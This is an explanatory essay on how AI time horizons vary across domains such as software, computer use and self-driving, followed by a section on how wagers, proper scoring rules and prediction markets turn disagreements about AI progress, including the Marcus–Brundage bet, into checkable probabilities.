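METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On software, competition mathematics and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double its horizon.

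Those levels are now out of date, and many were rough even at the time. Several benchmarks had no human times, so Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems to estimate the lengths of tasks in MATH. For LiveCodeBench, he used his own pace from practising for job interviews. Where only a benchmark's overall score was available, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. The Tesla figure comes from a website that tracks how far cars travel before the driver takes over. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's 20 months may not hold for self-driving in general.

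For some tasks, length is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video. That figure overstates the length of the work, because a question about a long video may concern only a few moments of it. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what a job paid. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage for tasks like these.

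### Behind, or falling behind

Like map reading in the earlier example, computer use can be far behind software without falling further behind. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If each doubling takes four months, computer use will reach software's present horizon in about 23 months. Software's horizon will have grown by then, but the lag will still be 23 months as long as both horizons keep doubling every four months.

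Self-driving's slow improvement was the more serious problem. A domain that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap between them widens by a factor of about five each year, or about 150 in three years. If the slower domain were also 50-fold behind today, it would need more than nine years to reach the faster one's current level.

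A skill that improves slowly therefore delays the date when AI will do a whole job more than a skill that starts low. METR's study couldn't show how common slowly improving skills are, because it covered few domains in which AI was weak. A later comparison, *Think Fast* (2026), measured how well models do when they can't write out their reasoning before answering. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across task categories. If that difference is real, the gap between the fastest and slowest categories grows by about 45% a year. But some categories contained few benchmarks, so much of the difference may be noise.

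These calculations treat each doubling as equally difficult, which is doubtful even for software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, whereas outside that range longer tasks were clearly harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard curve did. Other domains could have similar ranges at different task lengths, and progress in a domain would appear to speed up as AI passed through one.

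### Computer use a year later

OSWorld measures computer use with short desktop tasks that took people about two minutes each, and people completed about 72% of them. In 2025 the best system completed 42.5%, according to Epoch AI, which expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. Progress was a little slower than Epoch AI expected. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 83.4% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

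METR's shortcut for overall scores can convert these figures into rough horizons. If every task took two minutes and β were 0.6, the horizon would have grown from 1.4 to 13 minutes in about a year, or just over three doublings.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expenses claim in one task, the agent must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, check email and bank records, and respond to a new message that changes the task. With a limit of 500 steps and its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Two people had completed each task to check that it was possible, but we can't tell from this how often a typical user would succeed.

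By the same shortcut, a score of 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 20 minutes, reasonably close to the 13 minutes from the easier benchmark. Claude Mythos had a software horizon of about 16 hours that spring, so the computer-use horizon was still roughly 50 to 75 times shorter. METR found about the same gap in 2025, as we would expect if both domains had improved at the same rate. The estimate is crude because it compares two different models, ignores the spread of task lengths, and uses the β value from software, but it gives no evidence that computer use was catching up.

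Opus 4.8 scores much higher, at 54.8%, when it gets partial credit for each checkpoint it passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and those it failed to complete must have earned about 43% of the available credit on average. That is real progress, but a
partly completed task, such as an expenses claim, still needs someone to find out what is missing. The agents clicked and coded competently, but they failed because they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user.

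Comparing a partial-credit score with a full-completion score can make progress look much faster than it is. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Sol's score is a modest gain over the 54.8% partial-credit score from two months earlier, but it would be triple the 20.6% full-completion score. The tools allowed also matter. The main official results for OSWorld 2.0 typically come from agents that use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, whereas the system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could also type operating system commands.

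### Puzzles with and without notes

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on a model's *harness*, the software that passes it each task and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness is meant to treat all companies' models alike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, whereas OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

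| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by five, as much as one might expect from a new generation of model. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the provider's is closer to what a customer can use. GPT-6 Astra matched the human score of 100% only with the provider's harness, so that result is partly due to the surrounding software. But the best score on the standard harness also rose quickly, from under 1% at the March launch to 62.7% in September.

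### Office work and household robots

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. On average, the models succeeded 60% of the time. Success rates ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study included only tasks with a substantial written part.

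Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to just over 70%. Gains were similar on short and long tasks, and broadly similar across most kinds of job. This is some of the best evidence for equal speed, because the tasks come from nearly the whole economy. But it applies only to work that fits in a written prompt. Each example included all the information the model needed and required an answer of at most 700 words, and the researchers excluded tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would save less than 10% of the time. Such examples can hardly capture work like the grant management that Toner's colleague does at Georgetown.

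The study also found that the length of tasks models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's software trend. Mertens and colleagues warn that this number can be misleading. In their data, success rates hardly fall as tasks get longer, so a small upward shift in the curve greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 60%, known as the 60% horizon. A rise in success from 60% to 70% lengthens that horizon about 43-fold on their curve, but only about 2.6-fold with the steeper slope they estimated from METR's data. They prefer to describe progress as an increase of 8 to 10 percentage points a year in success rate.

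Newer results on professional work mostly compare models with one another. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, which agents do with real software, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the exam's partial-credit measure (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Astra's score covered 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months earlier. These scores don't show how often the models complete a whole task, or how a professional would score.

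A 50% horizon doesn't measure consistency, which a company needs before it can stop checking a model's answers. OpenAI's result on a test of financial analysis is more informative about this kind of reliability. The new Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

Physical work is much further behind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford HAI figure that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. The paper sets the human score at 100% on the assumption that people routinely do such tasks. A single figure doesn't show how fast robots are improving, so household robotics could be staying a fixed distance behind, like computer use, or falling further behind each year, like Tesla's cars.

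### A profile of ten abilities

Time horizons can't measure an ability that current models lack entirely, such as remembering last week's conversation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a long-established theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

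| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics, and hearing and speech account for 19 of the 30 points gained, while three abilities gained nothing. On this evidence, abilities improved at very different rates. Some of the gains came from adding new kinds of input, since the version of GPT-4 assessed couldn't process images or sound. The scale also has a ceiling, which GPT-5 had already reached in mathematics and in reading and writing. This can hide unevenness here, as it does in the jaggedness index.

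The zero for storing memories is the most important entry. To score above zero, a model would have to recall a novel draft or a grocery list from an earlier session. Developers partly make up for the missing memory by putting a whole project's documents into the context window, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider expensive and unworkable for tasks that build up weeks of context. They warn that a model with a total of 90 and a zero for memory would still be badly impaired, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They chose the equal weights themselves. Both models are now old, so the profile is more useful as a list of abilities to keep testing than as a description of AI in late 2026.

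### Who chooses the tasks

METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because nearly all consist of checkable tasks. It also suspects that researchers build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR's nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Epoch AI illustrates how much the choice of tasks matters with a speculative calculation that someone measuring AI by chess in the early 1990s would have found time horizons of hours or days.

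Saturation adds to the impression of speed. A benchmark is informative only while scores are rising, so popular benchmarks mostly show steep gains. People may stop running a test if scores stay near zero for years, and the record will then lack the slow domains that matter most for whole jobs.

Lists of things humans still do better have the opposite bias, because the people who compile them look for current failures. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed novel reasoning among the more durable human advantages, citing models' scores of under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 at its release in 2025, compared with a 62% success rate for human attempts. The same month, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the next edition of the puzzles under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Margondai and colleagues also listed a result from a paper first published in 2024, in which the best agents finished about 30% of tasks at a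 simulated software company. They do say that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next, but a reader who remembers only the list will expect AI to be worse than it is.

Both biases would shrink if researchers chose a broad list of tasks in advance, timed people on all of them, and kept testing new models on the whole list, including tasks on which models weren't improving. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) found that only a small number of benchmarks report how long their tasks take people, so few are ready for this kind of testing.

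## How wagers and scoring rules draw out a probability

Extending any of these trends takes judgement, so two people can read the same benchmark results and disagree by ten years about when AI will do a given job. Wagers and scoring rules turn such disagreements into probabilities that others can check.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* if some event happens. If the event's probability is *p*, the bettor's average gain is

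*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a* = *p*(*a* + *b*) − *a*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*), the *break-even probability*. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus (not the critic Gary Marcus) agrees to pay Remmelt $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026, and Remmelt agrees to pay Marcus $5,000 if it doesn't. The break-even probability is therefore 5/(5 + 25), or 16.67%. If both care only about their average gain, Remmelt thinks a crash is more likely than that and Marcus thinks it is less likely.

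An accepted wager therefore puts a lower bound on one side's probability and an upper bound on the other's, but the bounds can be very loose. In a larger wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll's side wins if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 60/300, or 20%, so Moll would have the same reason to accept whether he thought the chance was 19% or one in a million.

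A bettor reveals more by naming a price at which they would take either side. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the boom happens. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% and offers to buy or sell at 50 cents expects to lose 20 cents if the other person chooses to sell. If they offer 10 cents instead, they expect to lose the same amount if the other person chooses to buy. A price of 30 cents is the only one at which they expect no loss whichever side the other person takes. Most people would give a range instead, such as buying at 25 cents and selling at 35, which still shows that their estimate lies between 25% and 35%.

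This works less well when the bettor can guess what the other person thinks. If the opponent clearly believes the chance is 5%, the same bettor can name 10 cents, expect the opponent to sell, and gain 20 cents on average. Drawing the price at random removes the incentive to name a price that differs from one's own estimate. The bettor first names the highest price they would pay, then buys at the random price if it is lower. Their best limit is what they think the bet is worth, because a higher limit could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a good purchase.

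### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule needs no opponent. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The reported probability doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.25 from reporting 70% and 0.40 from reporting 100%.

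A rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't improve their expected score by misreporting their belief. Some natural rules aren't proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a meteorologist who reports a probability *q* of rain *q* if it rains and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. A meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, on average by reporting 60%, but 0.60 by reporting 100%. The meteorologist does best by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not. People still commonly use this rule, called the *linear score*, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field.

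Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed how badly the linear score can mislead. They took 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five computer forecasts that tended to agree too closely. The typical error was about 1.55 times the spread of the five forecasts. They then looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the linear score, which amounts to claiming almost no uncertainty.

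Gneiting and Raftery also review a theorem that links proper scores to wagers. Suppose a forecaster who reports *q* must buy a tiny ticket at every price below *q*. In total, the forecaster gains ½ − ½(1 − *q*)² if the event happens and loses ½*q*² if it doesn't. Apart from the fixed ½, which doesn't depend on *q*, the payoff in each case is minus half the Brier score. The Brier score thus amounts to equally sized bets at every possible price, and it is proper because an honest forecaster buys exactly the tickets with a positive expected profit.

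The *logarithmic score* is log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the measure developers use to train language models to predict the next token. In terms of tickets, it puts more money on bets at extreme prices, about 25 times as much at one cent as at 50 cents. The table shows both scores as penalties, with the logarithmic one in *bits*, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

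| Reported probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Bits, event happens | Bits, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 9.97 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen scores barely worse than one who gives it 99%. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is over three bits larger, and the penalty for a wrong report of 100% is infinite. Whether that is too harsh depends on how much damage false certainty does. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

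Forecasters can still gain by colluding under a proper scoring rule. Suppose two forecasters believe 40% and 80% and share their rewards. If both report 60%, their combined Brier score falls from 0.40 to 0.32 if the event happens, and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it doesn't. They gain either way, and whoever is paying them doesn't find out that they disagreed.

### Counting credit in bits

The logarithmic score also measures how much one result should change an observer's trust in two forecasters. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the observer multiplies the ratio of trust by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

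new weight of A / new weight of B = (old weight of A / old weight of B) × (*q*ₐ / *q*ᵦ)

If A said 80%, B said 20% and the event happened, the ratio of trust in A to trust in B quadruples. An observer who began with equal trust in both should now give A a weight of 80%. The base-2 logarithm of four is two, so A has gained two bits on B, which is the difference between their logarithmic scores. Gneiting and Raftery credit this result to I. J. Good, who called the quantity the "weight of evidence" in 1952. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, counted credit this way in a wager about the Mathematical Olympiad.

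The same ratio appears in gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets early but unreliable news of baseball results and can still bet at even money. If the news is right 60% of the time, betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate, which here means betting 20% of current wealth each time. More generally, if the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probability they assign to each, whatever the odds.

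Suppose A and B each have $100 and, at even money, split it between betting for and against an event according to the probabilities they assign. A puts $80 on the event and $20 against it, and B does the opposite. If the event happens, A ends up with $160 and B with $40, a ratio of four to one. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust A over B by the same ratio. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that money moves among any number of such bettors just as Bayes' rule would move an observer's trust.

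Adding up bits across linked questions can misstate a forecaster's lead. Suppose forecaster A gives each of ten AI skills an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, B gives each a 20% chance, and all ten arrive. Addition gives A a lead of 20 bits, or about a million to one. But if both expected the skills to arrive together or not at all, each in effect made one forecast, and A's lead should be two bits, or four to one. Bayes' rule uses the probability each forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. Adding separate scores gives the same result only if each forecaster considers the questions unrelated or updates each forecast after seeing the earlier results.

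### What distorts a wager

The break-even formula assumes that bettors care only about their average gain. Risk aversion is the most obvious exception. A bettor who has $20,000 and, like Kelly's gambler, values each doubling of wealth equally would need a probability of winning of about 63% to accept an even-money wager of $10,000. If this bettor honestly believed the probability was 58%, they would turn the wager down, so a refusal doesn't show that their stated belief is insincere.

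With a stake of $100, the same person would accept at 50.1%. But small stakes make other motives more important. If a bettor would pay $50 for the publicity, an even-money $100 wager becomes worthwhile at a probability of only 25%. The writer Freddie deBoer was open about such a motive in February 2026, when he wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that a wager was "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". He may well have believed he would win, but he also wanted people to notice the offer.

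The size of a stake is also an ambiguous sign of what a gambler believes. Many gamblers bet a fixed fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to following the formula in full with a belief between one's own and the market's. At a price of 50 cents, someone who puts the probability at 80% and bets half the recommended amount stakes the same share of their money as someone who puts it at 65% and bets the full amount.

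Long wagers also tie up money. Suppose both sides of the growth wager had to deposit their stakes until the end of 2033 without interest, and could have earned 3% a year elsewhere. MacAskill's side would need to believe that the chance of a boom was above about 25%, instead of 20%. Moll's side would need to believe that it was below 0.5%, because its $240,000 would have grown to almost $300,000 elsewhere. The favourite loses much more interest because it stakes more money.

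The loser may also fail to pay. If MacAskill's side expected only a 90% chance of collecting after a win, its break-even probability would rise from 20% to about 22%. The risk is greater when one party also decides who won. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a wager that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that the world economy changed dramatically. Caplan's public betting record gives him a reason to judge fairly, but Karnofsky has to trust him for decades.

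### Betting on the end of the world

If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on a bet, so Caplan has the optimist pay first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) gives the terms. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under human control.

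In April 2026 Caplan made a similar wager with Greg Colburn, which he announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030 if the world has not ended. At 3% real interest (interest above inflation), $250 would grow to about $279 over those 3.7 years. The break-even probability of repayment is therefore

250 × 1.03^3.7 / 500 ≈ 0.56

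Caplan gains on average if the chance of repayment is above 56%. The same calculation gives about 73% for the 2017 wager, which ran for almost 13 years, so he got much better terms the second time.

The wager doesn't show that Caplan puts the chance of survival above 56% or that Colburn puts it below. The 56% figure assumes that Caplan would otherwise certainly have the $279. That makes sense if the danger is that Colburn doesn't pay, but if the world ends, Caplan's other investments disappear too. If he was going to save the $250 anyway, the wager leaves him better off in every future where he is alive and Colburn pays, so even a saver who expected extinction would have reason to take it. The risk of extinction matters only to someone who would otherwise have spent the money before the world ended. Caplan described the 2017 wager in much the same way, as mainly a bet that real interest rates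 would stay below 5.5%. His writing makes clear that he scorns the idea of AI-driven extinction, but the wager adds little evidence of that.

Colburn's side is no easier to interpret. He has in effect taken a loan at about 20% real interest. He won't have to repay it if everyone dies, but the same is true of an ordinary loan. If he could have borrowed at 10% above inflation, he would have owed about $356 in 2030 instead of $500, so the wager would be the worse deal no matter how likely he thought extinction was. His acceptance suggests that he couldn't borrow that cheaply, or that he was willing to risk a few hundred dollars to take a public stand. The wager doesn't establish that he thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 44%.

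Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and argues that they would if they took their own view seriously. He has a point about people who are nearly certain of an early end and want to spend more on themselves. But someone who puts the chance of an early end at 50% would have the same chance of living with the debt. Many pessimists would also rather spend their remaining years trying to prevent the disaster, which a reputation for unpaid debts could make harder.

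People also challenge pessimists to explain why they don't bet through the stock market. *Betting on AI risk* describes two common replies: some say they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich, while others say that markets can't price an event no one can foresee. The first reply shows only that they expected AI to be valuable, not that they expected it to be deadly. The second is hard to test, but a simpler explanation is enough: an investment that pays out only after everyone is dead is worthless to its owner, so its price can't measure the danger.

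### From many wagers to one price

A *prediction market* lets many people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Someone who buys at 30 cents risks 30 cents to win 70, so they break even on average if the event's probability is 30%. The seller risks 70 cents to win 30 and gains on average if the probability is lower. If more people want to buy than sell, the price rises until the two sides match. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the two biggest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, passed $150 billion in lifetime trading in April 2026.

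Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if every trader follows Kelly's formula, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. After A's win, for example, A holds 80% of the money. If A gives the next event a 50% chance and B gives it 90%, the price will be 58 cents. Traders who do well gain influence, so the price moves toward the beliefs of those with better records, even if no individual changes their mind. In a market of 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the price's total logarithmic penalty can never exceed the best trader's by more than 6.6 bits, however many questions they trade. Real traders don't all follow the formula, and a rich newcomer can move a price before losing any money.

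The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that uses a scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that traders take turns changing the probability, and each receives their own score minus the previous trader's. With the logarithmic score, a trader who raises the estimate from 50% to 80% gains 0.68 bits if the event happens and loses 1.32 bits if it doesn't. Traders are paid only for improving the estimate, so one who leaves it unchanged earns nothing.

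A market is well calibrated if contracts priced at 30 cents pay out about 30% of the time, and likewise at other prices. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably calibrated shortly before settlement. For more distant events, contracts on likely outcomes were priced too low and those on unlikely outcomes too high, a pattern called the *favourite–longshot bias*. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found the same bias on Kalshi, where prices also became more accurate as markets approached closing. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), the bias appeared at long horizons in every subject studied.

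Tied-up money helps explain this. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) points out that traders will enter only if they expect to earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a contract settles in ten years on a market that pays no interest, and traders could earn 3% a year elsewhere. At a price of 10 cents, a seller must put up 90 cents to get back at most $1, when the same money would grow to about $1.21 elsewhere. Selling therefore makes no sense at that price, even if the event is impossible, and no one would sell below about 26 cents. A price of 20 cents on some AI achievement in 2036 could therefore mean that traders think it has a one in five chance, or that sceptics can earn more elsewhere. Paying interest on traders' positions would reduce the problem.

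Larger stakes don't necessarily make prices more accurate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that on Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts were less well calibrated than trades of a single contract. It estimated that a 70-cent price corresponded to a probability of roughly 81% in the large trades and 73% in the small ones. The difference did not appear reliably on Polymarket, so it may reflect how Kalshi works rather than how people bet.

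Markets could in principle show whether traders expect AI skills to arrive together. If each of ten skills has its own contract and another contract pays only if all ten arrive, a high price for the combined contract relative to the separate ones would suggest that traders think the skills are closely linked. However, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* found that Kalshi's combined bets on different sports games cost more than the separate prices implied, even though the results of different games should be nearly unrelated. A high price for the combined AI contract could reflect the same overpricing.

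### Should people bet on their claims?

The best argument for wagering is still that it makes people define their terms. MacAskill and Moll's group had to define explosive growth as 15% in a year, and Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage reduced a broad dispute about AI to ten tasks. A wager also leaves a public record, and people who exaggerate can lose money on it. Commentators rarely lose anything when they predict a revolution every year and it doesn't come, or when they keep dismissing progress that then arrives.

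But a culture of betting favours people with spare money and a taste for risk. It also favours questions that are easy to settle, which may not be the important ones. deBoer would rather not argue about forecasts, and asks people who make extreme claims about AI to show him what it is doing now. That standard is reasonable for claims about the present, but it can't help people who have to decide today about a danger or a career ten years away. They need probabilities whether or not anyone bets on them.

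A wager is also a crude way to award credit, because the payment depends on the odds and not on what the bettors believed. Suppose one bettor in the growth wager gives a boom a 50% chance and the other gives it 2%. If no boom comes, the sceptic gains about one bit of credit, and if one comes, the believer gains 4.6. If their probabilities were 25% and 15%, the same results would be worth only 0.2 and 0.7 bits, although the same money would change hands. Bettors who publish their probabilities along with their stakes let others work out how much the result should count.

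## Turning a disagreement about AI tasks into a wager

Gary Marcus thinks generative AI is overrated, while Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, expects very rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, Brundage bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of a list of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Marcus had been looking for someone to bet against for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) recounts that he offered to bet Elon Musk in 2022, when Musk suggested that AGI might arrive before 2029. Marcus says he has since offered Musk a million-dollar bet twice and received no reply either time.

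### The terms

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list tasks that come to the following in short form:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented details.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious inventions.
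4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human involvement.
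9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. By their count, ordinary adults could do four of the ten tasks, two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do.

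If Brundage loses, he donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus's acceptance suggests at most that he puts that chance below 91%, and the published terms include a warning against inferring his beliefs from the odds.

Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities for the $22,000. This reduces the loss for whoever is wrong but leaves the break-even probability unchanged. If Brundage thought that Marcus's charity did 90% as much good per dollar as his own choice, losing would cost him the equivalent of $2,000 instead of $20,000.

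A panel of judges chosen by agreement between the two bettors will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone, and can take months. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if no one has built a system for it, for instance because the task has no commercial value. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but a system built entirely for one task doesn't qualify, and neither do ten completely separate systems.

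### How correlation changes the odds

If each task has the same probability *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance that AI does at least eight is

P(8 or more) = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

There are 45 ways to miss exactly two of the ten tasks and 10 ways to miss exactly one. At *p* = 0.6, the result is about 0.17. If AI instead does all ten or none, the chance of at least eight is 0.6. Someone who believes in even progress could therefore be more than three times as confident that Brundage will win as someone who doesn't, even though both give each task the same probability.

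The truth may lie between these extremes. Suppose AI progress has a 60% chance of going well, which would give each task a 90% chance, and a 40% chance of going badly, which would give each task a 15% chance. The overall probability per task is still 60%, but the chance of at least eight is now about 56%, so a common cause can matter a great deal even if it doesn't determine every result.

We would need someone's probability for each task, as well as for the whole wager, to tell whether they believe in even progress. A person who gives 60% for each task and 50% for eight or more must expect the tasks to succeed or fail together to some extent. We can't tell whether Brundage expects this from the odds he accepted. To break even, he needs about 89% per task if the tasks are independent and 91% if they all succeed or fail together, so he has to be very confident about nearly all of them in either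 case.

With a low threshold, correlation has the opposite effect. If AI has a 10% chance of doing each of ten tasks, its chance of doing at least one is 65% if the tasks are independent, but only 10% if they succeed or fail together. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer had a low threshold, since they would lose if more than one listed event occurred, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

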